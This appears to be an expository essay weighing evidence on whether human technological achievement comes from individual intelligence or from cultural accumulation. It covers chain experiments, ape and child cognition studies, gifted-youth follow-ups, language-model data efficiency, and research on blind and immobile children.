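Even a strong effect of population size on technology would not show that individual ability matters little. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities and asks what else could make their technologies differ. A comparison that holds ability constant cannot measure its importance, just as comparing fields sown with identical seed cannot show how much the seed matters.

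Ability has a large effect in Henrich's formula. Suppose that learners of a harder kind of archery typically fall 160 points short of the grandmaster, with b still at 20. The critical population is then about 1,700. If better learners cut the shortfall to 120 points, the critical population drops to 227. Cutting the shortfall by a quarter therefore helps preserve the skill as much as a sevenfold increase in population. In Kremer's formula, doubling each person's inventiveness has the same effect as doubling the number of people.

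Exceptional individuals have a central role in Henrich's model. In the class of 1,000 archers, the average novice scores about 42, and the next class improves because one person scored 180. The formula applies whether that person was talented or lucky, and counts of tools or patents cannot show which.

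## Laboratory experiments on groups that improve a technology

In a laboratory, researchers can directly test whether the people who improve a technology understand it, which counts of tools and patents cannot show. They can also control how many people work on a problem and how much each person sees of the others' work. Most of these experiments use a transmission chain, in which each participant takes over a task from an earlier participant, so a "generation" lasts minutes.

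Caldwell and Millen pioneered the approach. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes their groups of four, which built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay as newcomers gradually replaced earlier members. The towers grew taller, and in a second task paper aeroplanes flew further over successive attempts, although *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* notes that a different person made each attempt.

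Results do not always improve along a chain. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, children aged four and a half to six tried to build something as tall as possible after seeing what the two previous children had built. They did no better than children who had seen no earlier attempts.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published a chain experiment that also measured understanding. French university students had to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could be set in 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. A participant chose a setting on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights and released the wheel, and a program timed it.

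The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin, and is smallest when all the weights are near the axle. The wheel gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. But moving a weight outwards to do this also increases the moment of inertia, so the best setting is a compromise.

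Fourteen chains of five people took part, with five attempts per person. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the previous participant's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Participants earned more if their own wheels and the next person's were fast. They then took a test in which they predicted, for each of ten pairs of wheels, which wheel would be faster or whether there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

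The average speed on a participant's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum. Test scores stayed almost the same, at 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Guessing would give 3.3.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speeds rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, while 32 received one that covered a single principle and 18 received something irrelevant. People who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. Derex, Bonnefon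 and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, likewise found that an inherited theory narrowed the solutions people tried, whether or not it was accurate.

Derex and his co-authors concluded that people can greatly improve a technology over generations by keeping what works, without understanding why it works. The results support a slightly narrower conclusion, that the improvement did not depend on better understanding. Later participants made faster wheels and understood them no better than earlier participants did. But every generation scored above chance, and participants tended to choose sensible settings, with the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper downhill side. Each newcomer seems to have had roughly the same partial understanding and applied it from a better starting point.

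The experiment also had no participants who made all 25 attempts alone, so it cannot show whether a chain of five people does better than one person with the same number of attempts, who would remember all of them.

### Critics and replications

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that researchers have explained cumulative technology mainly by social abilities, such as teaching and imitation, and have neglected technical reasoning, which is the ability to reason about physical objects and apply lessons from one situation to another.

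Their group in Lyon suspected that the wheel experiment's test was flawed, according to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. "No difference" was never the right answer, but participants may have expected it to be right about a third of the time. Anyone who chose it that often could score no more than six or seven out of ten. The group rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also tested a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that both also rose when participants inherited only partial or degraded information.

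The "no difference" option probably does not explain the whole disagreement. If it misled every generation equally, it would lower all the scores but not necessarily hide a rise. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment without the option in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. Scores rose slightly but were unrelated to how fast a participant's wheels were.

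Högberg and colleagues graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4, and the average grade did rise, by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. People who wrote better theories also built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. But the faster wheels may have led to the better theories, because somebody who inherits two fast wheels and a good description of them can write a good description without having worked out much about the physics.

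These experiments tested whether understanding and speed rose together. To find out how much reasoning contributes, researchers have to vary how useful it is. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied its usefulness in two online experiments with 450 people each. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others saw only four sliders, which produced the same payoffs as the wheel's weights. For a third group, the researchers assigned payoffs to slider settings at random, so a good setting gave no clue about where to find a better one. No way of choosing among untried settings could then be better than any other, as in the no free lunch theorem.

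Each attempt paid between 0 and 40 pence. The table shows how much the average payoff rose from one generation to the next.

| What participants worked with | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders with random payoffs | 1.3p | 1.0p |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.6p | 1.0p |
| A visible wheel | 1.2p | 0.7p |

Payoffs rose even when reasoning about the sliders was useless, so keeping good settings and passing them on is enough for some improvement. But reasoning helped a good deal. In the first experiment, people whose payoffs followed the wheel's behavior earned about 11 pence more per attempt than people with random payoffs. Part of this difference came from a lucky start, because beginners tended to place the sliders symmetrically and symmetrical wheels always rolled. The second experiment removed this advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding the slowest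 wheel that still reached the end. The difference then fell to 3.9 pence, about as much as four handovers added when the payoffs were random.

Most of that benefit came in the first three generations. In the second experiment, the best settings were close to many at which the wheel did not roll at all, and a rough idea of what made a wheel slow did little to help participants avoid those settings. Saral and colleagues conclude that partial understanding helps most while there are still large improvements to find.

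Participants who could see the wheel chose more sensible settings at first, but did no better overall than those who saw only sliders. This is evidence against the view that improvement depends on a special ability to reason about physical objects, though reasoning in general could still play a large role.

### What Hadza bow makers know

Students who spend twenty minutes with an unfamiliar wheel may differ from people who depend on a tool. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making them as early as age three.

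Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they asked questions such as whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to pull, or if the string were farther from the inside of the bow. The researchers compared the answers with engineering studies of bows.

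The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Nobody stood out as an expert on how bows work. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, so decades of making and using bows had apparently taught them little more about the mechanics. Like the families who process cassava without knowing what each step does, the bow makers can maintain a technology they only partly understand.

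However, an interview may underestimate what a craftsman knows, because much skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. A man who cannot predict the effect of a change to a bow may still notice it when he draws the bow. The Hadza also inherited a bow that already worked well. Their answers show how much understanding people need to keep making it, but the people who first developed it may have understood more or less than that. Harris thinks the two explanations are compatible, and says that some important features of Hadza bows and arrows are more likely to involve causal knowledge.

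### Group size and connection

Chains with one person per generation leave out the most important advantage in the collective-brain account, the number of people who can learn from one another. In a 2013 experiment, Derex, Beugin, Godelle and Raymond had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game after seeing how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In larger groups, skills deteriorated less, improvements were more frequent, and players more often maintained both crafts.

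Muthukrishna, Shulman, Vasilescu and Henrich (2014) compared people who could learn from one predecessor with people who could learn from five. In one task, participants reproduced a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, those with five predecessors improved much more. In the other task, participants tied a complicated system of knots, starting with a first generation that had received training. Having five predecessors helped later generations retain more of the skill.

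These results agree with Henrich's model, in which a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional performer whom others can copy, but they do not show that a group adds anything beyond that. Sixteen players make eight times as many attempts as two, so if they share their results, they should find better designs even if they all search blindly. Someone with five predecessors can also combine the best parts of several people's methods.

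Groups can develop better solutions when their members have less contact with each other. Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six a problem in which each improvement made only some further improvements possible. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's solutions, while others were split into subgroups that had only occasional contact. Members of the fully connected groups quickly copied whoever was doing best, so they all followed the same path. The partly connected groups explored more than one path and later combined what they had found, which gave them complex solutions that no fully connected group reached.

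This experiment supports Henrich and Muthukrishna's warning about too much connection, but Derex and Boyd built the task so that the best solutions required separate lines of work. If there had been only one good path, splitting the group would probably have slowed it down. The experiment shows that people readily abandon alternatives to copy success, but not how often this is a mistake outside the laboratory. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* lists larger groups, partial connection, teaching and language among the conditions that make cumulative improvement more likely.

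### From short tasks to open-ended invention

The wheel tasks leave out most of what an inventor has to do. Participants know the goal, receive an exact score within moments, and can change only four things. They cannot add a fifth spoke or build a sledge instead. Saral and colleagues point out that their task does not involve adapting a solution to a new purpose or combining ideas from different fields. Both may require reasoning that small adjustments do not.

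Workable solutions are also common in these tasks. The best of 25 settings chosen at random will, on average, be better than 96% of all the settings, however many there are. This is useful for a wheel, because about a third of the settings in the first online experiment produced wheels that rolled to the end of the track. If only one design in a billion worked, a design better than 96% of the others would almost certainly still be useless. Most inventions are closer to this second case, since the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. The success of the chains with random payoffs therefore shows that chance and copying can improve something when workable versions are common, but it is little evidence about whether blind attempts could produce an engine.

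Short experiments may also underestimate populations. A real craft can draw on thousands of people over centuries, while a chain has one person per generation, and its best setting is lost if that person does not pass it on. Högberg and colleagues add that participants never handled the wheel and often did not notice it at first. People who make real tools learn partly by handling them, so the results may not apply to them.

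Individuals also had little chance to show what careful thought can do. In the original experiment they could take as long as they liked over each setting, but they had only five attempts at an unfamiliar problem. Those with a background in physics or engineering scored no better on the test than the rest. By contrast, Saral and colleagues could simulate the wheel from its equations of motion, calculate the payoff of all 20,736 settings, and identify the best. Someone who knows those equations can find the best setting without rolling a wheel, though they too will have learned the mechanics from other people.

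## Tests of apes, children and gifted adults

To find out how much individual ability contributes, researchers would like to compare learners with the same access to culture. They have tested toddlers against apes, followed gifted children from one society into adulthood, and trained computer programs on about as many words as a child hears. None of these comparisons makes access to culture exactly equal; even a two-year-old, for example, has spent two years among people who talk, point and hand over toys.

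### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at everything. The researchers instead favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans have a special early talent for learning from and communicating with others, and acquire most of their other abilities through it. If so, small children should beat apes only at social tasks.

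Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes. Six social tasks tested whether participants could copy a solution, communicate, and tell what someone else was looking at or trying to do. The table shows the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
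| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding a hint about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Showing a person where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |

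The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well, but they depend heavily on two tasks with very few trials. The stick task had only one trial. Without it, the averages on physical tasks would be about 73% for the children and 67% for the chimpanzees. The copying task had three trials, and without it the children's lead on social tasks would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on all three tasks that required working out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human talent may be for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

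Toddlers are also a poor guide to adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and mostly grown, while the children's brains had many years of development left. Humans could tie with chimpanzees at these ages and still have a large advantage later, even on physical tasks. Testing adults would not settle the question, because adults have had both a longer development and decades of culture, and nobody can separate the effects of the two.

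Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that such studies are unfair to the apes. The children had grown up in families where people point at things every day, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and took their tests in cages. In an earlier study of whether apes and children could follow a pointing finger, the children did better on average, but two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Two animals are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the children's lead came from their upbringing. Herrmann and colleagues answer that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the apes' partner was a human or another ape.

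The tests themselves may not be very sensitive to general intelligence. According to *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, baboons and macaques did about as well as apes on almost the same tasks. Either apes are no more intelligent than monkeys, or the tasks fail to measure much of what makes apes more intelligent. If the tasks do fail in this way, they could also fail to measure much of toddlers' intelligence.

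### A puzzle box in three stages

In cumulative culture, each improvement builds on the last, so copying one solution is not enough. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested for cumulative culture with a puzzle box in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Sliding a door released a small reward, such as a piece of carrot for an animal or a sticker for a child. Pressing a button then let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one.

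One of 33 chimpanzees who had the box for 30 hours reached the third stage, and no capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. In other chimpanzee groups, a trained member showed the rest how to open all three stages, but this helped very little. But 15 of 35 children aged three and four reached the third stage, although each group had only two and a half hours. The children told one another which button to push, copied one another, and gave away 215 of the stickers they won. All 15 had received instructions or gifts or had mostly copied others, while none of the 11 children without such support reached the third stage. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity explained the children's success.

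The earlier study had not tested whether a child could open the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to another 35 children, one at a time, and nine of them reached the third stage within 20 minutes. The groups had done better overall, but mainly because more of their members completed the first stage. Of the children who did so, 15 of 27 in the groups and 9 of 16 working alone reached the third stage, or 56% in both cases. Reindl and colleagues suggest that being in a group may have made children keener to explore the box.

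The box test therefore turned out to be better evidence of individual ability than of cumulative culture. Working alone, a quarter of the children did in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees did in 30 hours. But the children had some cultural help, since an adult had told them there were stickers to win and they had grown up with doors, buttons and dials.

### Learning from others as a form of intelligence

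Joseph Henrich holds that natural selection gave humans special mental adaptations for learning from one another. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, Clarke and Heyes (2017) ask why cultural evolution could not have produced those skills too. They think humans inherit a tolerant temperament, an interest in other people, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control their thoughts. Children, in their account, then learn skills such as imitation from the people around them.

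Clarke and Heyes cite a study of more than 100 babies that found no sign of imitation in the first nine weeks of life. They also cite a study of twins that attributed only 30% of the differences in two-year-olds' imitation to genes. The twin study is weaker evidence that imitation is learned than it looks, because it only measures what causes differences between children. For example, accidents cause most differences in how many fingers adults have, even though people have fingers because of their genes.

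In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute human uniqueness to a larger general capacity to process information and share it between memory, attention and learning. They argue that this capacity could also explain results that seem to show that humans have a special social talent. A small increase in capacity can create a new ability. For example, an animal can recognise the pattern ABAB only if it can hold at least four items in memory, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

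One well-known result seems to contradict this. Trained chimpanzees often beat people at remembering the order of numbers that flash briefly on a screen, according to *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016). But the chimpanzees had practised a great deal, and Silberberg and Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practise do about as well.

Collins also asks why people had so much spare capacity for culture. The language of a small-scale society may have 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. Brains that evolved in small societies can evidently hold far more culture than those societies had. Collins suspects that IQ tests may simply measure skill at learning from others.

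If so, culture and intelligence are compatible explanations. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, and most learning is from other people. A person who learns algebra, a second language and the rules of chess shows a general ability even without inventing anything. The ape studies support a narrower claim, that humans are further ahead of apes at learning solutions from others than at finding them alone.

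### What the g factor shows

Comparisons within one society reduce cultural differences between the people tested. They supply most of the evidence for the g factor, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed to explain the correlations between test scores. According to *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, g accounts for at least 40% of the variation in scores. If it accounts for exactly 40% on each of two tests that have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is 0.4. People who score 15 points above the mean on one test will then average 6 points above the mean on the other. The two abilities are related, but many people can still be good at one and poor at the other.

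Researchers disagree about what g is. *Investigating the Relation of Intelligence and Executive Functions in Children and Adolescents* describes how Raymond Cattell and John Horn denied that there is a single general factor, while John Carroll placed one above eight narrower abilities. The correlations would appear even without a single general ability in the brain if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them.

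The factor is also less visible within one person than between people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports that 101 young adults did nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. Each person's good and bad days affected the tasks less uniformly than the lasting differences between people did. In one study of chimpanzees, cited in *A Modular Mind?*, a single factor could not account for the differences between individuals.

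Henrich told Patel that IQ is a set of abilities that happened to bring success in the institutions of the twentieth century. He pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores from one generation to the next. In many countries scores rose by about three points a decade, much faster than genes could have changed. They rose even on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. According to *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)*, Cattell's theory treats this ability as innate and independent of culture. Test scores are therefore unreliable for comparing different eras or societies, but researchers can still use them to test whether people who score higher than others of their time and country go on to discover and invent more.

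### Gifted children as adults

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish very able children from exceptional ones, so the study gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an entrance test for American universities. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski later took over the study and have followed its participants for decades.

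The children in the top 1% still differ considerably from one another. On the usual IQ scale, the top 1% begins at about 135, and one person in 10,000 scores above about 156. That 21-point gap is as large as the one between an average person and someone at the edge of the top 8%.

These differences predict achievement. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. The higher their mathematics score by age 13, the more likely they were to have a scientific publication or a patent. This was true within each group of people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so the higher scorers' advantage did not come only from getting more education. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) reported on 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, compared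 with about 2% of Americans.

The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people with the highest IQs achieve little. Henrich's version of the claim, that the most creative people are not those with the highest IQs, can still be true, because very few people have such scores. For every person in the top one in 10,000, there are 99 others in the top 1%. Even if that person were five times as likely as each of the others to make a major invention, the others together would make 95% of the inventions.

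The same arithmetic weakens a popular example. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two children he tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. If 50 Americans of that generation won Nobel Prizes in science, and all 50 belonged to the top 1% of some 40 million people, a group of 1,500 from that top 1% would contain only 0.2 winners on average. Terman's group would probably have had none even if a high IQ were essential.

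Shockley later studied differences in achievement himself. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, cites his 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. It also mentions the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The people in both examples already had years of training in their subject, so access to knowledge cannot easily explain the whole difference.

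None of this evidence completely separates the brain's effect from that of circumstances. Children who do well on the SAT at 12 often have educated parents and good schools, and a high score itself brings opportunities, including the accelerated courses that Stanley's programme promoted. An early test score may therefore partly measure circumstances, as may the personal factor Q in scientific careers. Most people who score in the top 1% never patent anything, so a high score is far from sufficient.

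### Learning language from few words

Language models let researchers ask how much a very different learner gets from the same culture. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares 100 million words to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years, or about 21,000 words a day. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many, and a child hearing 21,000 words a day would need about 1.4 million years to hear them all.

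The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since Llama 3 also learned programming, many languages and more facts than any person knows. In the BabyLM Challenge, a fairer test held since 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. In 2025 the organisers added a track for models that learn through feedback and interaction (*BabyLM Turns 3*, 2025). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that some entries in that track and in the 100-million-word track beat the best methods of earlier years. Entries that used more computing power did not always do better. The difference between children and machines therefore depends partly on training methods, which are still improving.

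Sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from little data, counts against the view that people overestimate human intelligence. Henrich and Muthukrishna credit the sharing of information for human achievement, but sharing only makes information available. A chimpanzee raised in a human home hears much the same words as a child but never learns to talk, and a language model usually needs vastly more words than a child does. A child's brain must therefore contribute a great deal to what the child learns from its culture.

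The usual reply is that evolution gave the child a head start. A language model typically begins training with random settings, while natural selection has shaped the structure of a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a fair count of the child's data would include the lives and deaths of all its ancestors.

This head start cannot include much stored knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. Humans and chimpanzees differ in about 35 million single letters, which amounts to less than ten megabytes. Genes can help build a brain that learns language easily, but they do not encode any particular language, such as English or Japanese.

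The reply also changes the explanation of human ability more than the estimate of it. If evolution made children good learners, then trial and error did produce human intelligence, as the wider claim says, but it did so by producing an ability that each child is born with. On this view, a machine probably needs a substitute for that inheritance. Training on trillions of words may partly provide one, because a trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples.

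A second reply is that children learn from more than words. They see what people are talking about, handle it and ask questions. Yann LeCun has estimated that by the age of four a child's eyes have taken in at least as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. If that visual data explains why children can learn from so few words, blind children should need many more words.

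## Studies of people with limited movement, senses or social contact

Blind children do not appear to need many more words than sighted children to learn to talk. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) reviews research in which blind children learned grammar on the same timetable as sighted children, although other parts of their development varied from child to child. It also cites a 2025 finding by Campbell and colleagues that the language blind children hear is not systematically different from what sighted children hear. Visual data therefore cannot be the main reason children learn to talk from so few words, unless touch and hearing make up for its absence in blind children.

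This is a problem for some versions of the embodiment thesis but not for others. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* holds that symphonies and scientific theories require language and four other ingredients: invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment. People who say that thought depends on a body may mean any of three things:

- A mind needs a body in order to develop.
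- People use the brain's systems for sensing and moving when they think, even when they are sitting still.
- A body supplies useful information, which a learner might also get in another way.

If human minds cannot develop without bodies, an AI might need a body too. If people merely happen to think with their sensory and motor systems, an AI could think differently, just as a calculator multiplies by a different method from a person. If a body is only a source of information, an AI could do without one as long as text, pictures or other records contain the same information.

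### Kittens and crawling infants

The best-known evidence that movement matters for development comes from kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein took ten pairs, most of which had grown up in the dark, and put each pair in a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a circle, and its harness pulled the other round in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. After an average of about 30 hours, they placed each kitten on a plank between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one covered with glass. The kittens that had walked chose the shallow side, while those that had been pulled showed no preference.

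Held concluded that animals must move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. In a later experiment, each kitten walked with one eye uncovered and rode in the carriage with only the other uncovered. The kittens avoided the deep side when they used the eye they had walked with, but not when they used the other, so the passengers in the earlier experiment had not simply become timid or clumsy. However, those passengers behaved normally after two days of running free in a lit room, so riding had delayed the skill without preventing it.

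Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe an experiment that tested whether the passengers had just been bored. Some kittens watched toy cars race round a track, and others could start their own cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one without walking, which suggests that attention mattered more than walking. Bermejo and colleagues point out that these kittens were not completely passive, since they could move their heads. The passengers may also have seen depth perfectly well without knowing what to do about it, according to *Where Is the Action in Perception?*

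Later studies also conflicted with Held's findings in adults. In his experiments, people wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for this if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair, or even if they controlled the wheelchair themselves. But several later studies found that people adapted equally well when they were moved passively, and some found that they adapted without moving at all.

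Research on human infants has mostly used a hiding game. An experimenter hides a toy in one place several times and lets the baby find it, then hides it in a second place while the baby watches. Until they are about a year old, babies usually keep searching where the toy was hidden before. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes a study by Kermoian and Campos of babies who were all eight and a half months old. When the babies had to wait three seconds before searching, 76% of those who had been moving around by themselves for at least nine weeks looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move around by themselves.

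Early brain maturity is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it might help babies both crawl sooner and search better. Some of the successful babies used wheeled walkers, which let babies move around before they can crawl. Practice also seems to matter. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, cite a study in which babies with less than four weeks' experience of moving around did no better than babies with none.

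Crawling may help because it lets babies explore, which they can also do with their hands. Schwarzer, Freitag and Schum (2013), in *How Crawling and Manual Object Exploration are Related*, showed 48 nine-month-olds a rotating object and then its mirror image. The 24 crawlers looked longer at the mirror image, so they apparently noticed it was a different object. Babies who could not crawl but had explored toy blocks with their hands tended to notice this too.

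The long-term effects are less clear. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière mention one study in which early movers had better spatial memory well into adulthood. In their own group's research, how much children explored predicted their spatial memory at ages four and six, but the age at which they began to move around did not.

### Children who never crawled or walked

Children who have never been able to move around by themselves provide a stronger test. Many have cerebral palsy, which is caused by damage to the developing brain that can affect thought independently of movement. Spinal muscular atrophy is more informative because it destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles and usually leaves intelligence intact.

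Rivière's laboratory studied children aged about two to three with type 2 of the disease, who can sit but not crawl or walk. None had ever driven a motorised wheelchair. In one experiment, 12 of them watched someone hide an object under one of several cups on a tray and then turn the tray halfway round. They found the object as often as healthy children of the same age. In another, 14 children had to work out where an object was after someone moved it out of sight, and did better than the healthy children.

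A third experiment tested whether 12 French-speaking children with the disease understood and used words for spatial relations. They understood the words as well as the healthy children did and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children find difficult.

These studies were small. With 12 children in each group, an experiment is likely to detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation. But the children with the disease were ahead in two of the three experiments, so the researchers probably did not miss a large deficit. The results do not contradict the studies of crawling, because babies who crawl late may fall behind at eight months and catch up by age two or three.

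The children may have learned about space in other ways. Since they could not fetch things, they had to ask other people, and it would have helped to say exactly where things were, as in "the toy behind the chair". They may also have watched more carefully. In the experiment where they did better than the healthy children, they were slower to reach on the first attempt but not on the second, so weak muscles alone cannot explain the delay. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around is neither necessary nor sufficient for spatial skills, but warn that these children's brains may develop differently.

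Children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, the more severe form, cannot sit unaided. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* reports an Italian study in which 81% of babies with type 1 had normal language comprehension at eight months. This is a weak test, because healthy babies understand few words at that age. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with type 1 whose thinking was impaired. Two cases cannot show how common this is, and the impairment could come from the lack of movement, the disease itself or the breathing failure it causes.

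### What people born blind know about colour and seeing

Blind people are good evidence against Aristotle's belief that nobody could think without mental images, if "images" means pictures. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported in 1985 that blind children use "look", "see" and the names of colours appropriately from an early age. When asked to look up, Kelli, one of the blind children they studied, raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. Kelli had learned the word "look" from sighted people and adapted it to mean exploring something with her hands.

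Blind adults also know the finer differences between such words. Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar in meaning pairs of words were, including visual verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". The two groups gave virtually the same answers, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared the brain activity of 21 blind and 22 sighted people. An area on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to verbs responded equally in both groups to verbs about light. Its activity also distinguished those verbs from verbs about sounds or actions about as well in blind people as in sighted people.

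The gaps in blind people's knowledge mostly concern things that they cannot touch and that other people seldom describe:

- Blind children know fewer words for things that sighted people can see but not touch, such as the moon. In some studies blind children also made more errors with speech sounds that are visible on the lips.
- Blind and sighted adults agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted adults judged bears to be larger than cows.
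- Most blind adults in one study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they did not use colour when they sorted them into groups.
- Early blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

The findings about animals and fruit come from *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. The finding about heavy colours comes from *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018). *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found that blind and sighted people share most of their knowledge of concepts and differ most about animals. People often mention that elephants are huge but have little reason to compare a bear with a cow.

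People can therefore get much of the useful information that sight supplies from language instead. This supports the wider claim about accumulation, because blind people learn about light and colour from a culture that sighted people built. It also counts against the claim that a person can understand these subjects only through direct experience. In people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision also responds to language. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this may explain why they sometimes understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do.

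### A failed test of the body's role in understanding

The idea that people use their motor systems to understand language drew much of its support from an experiment published in 2002. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". People answered by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies. They started to move sooner when the two directions matched, as if they had prepared for the movement by imagining it. Researchers called this the action-sentence compatibility effect. It was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the average response time.

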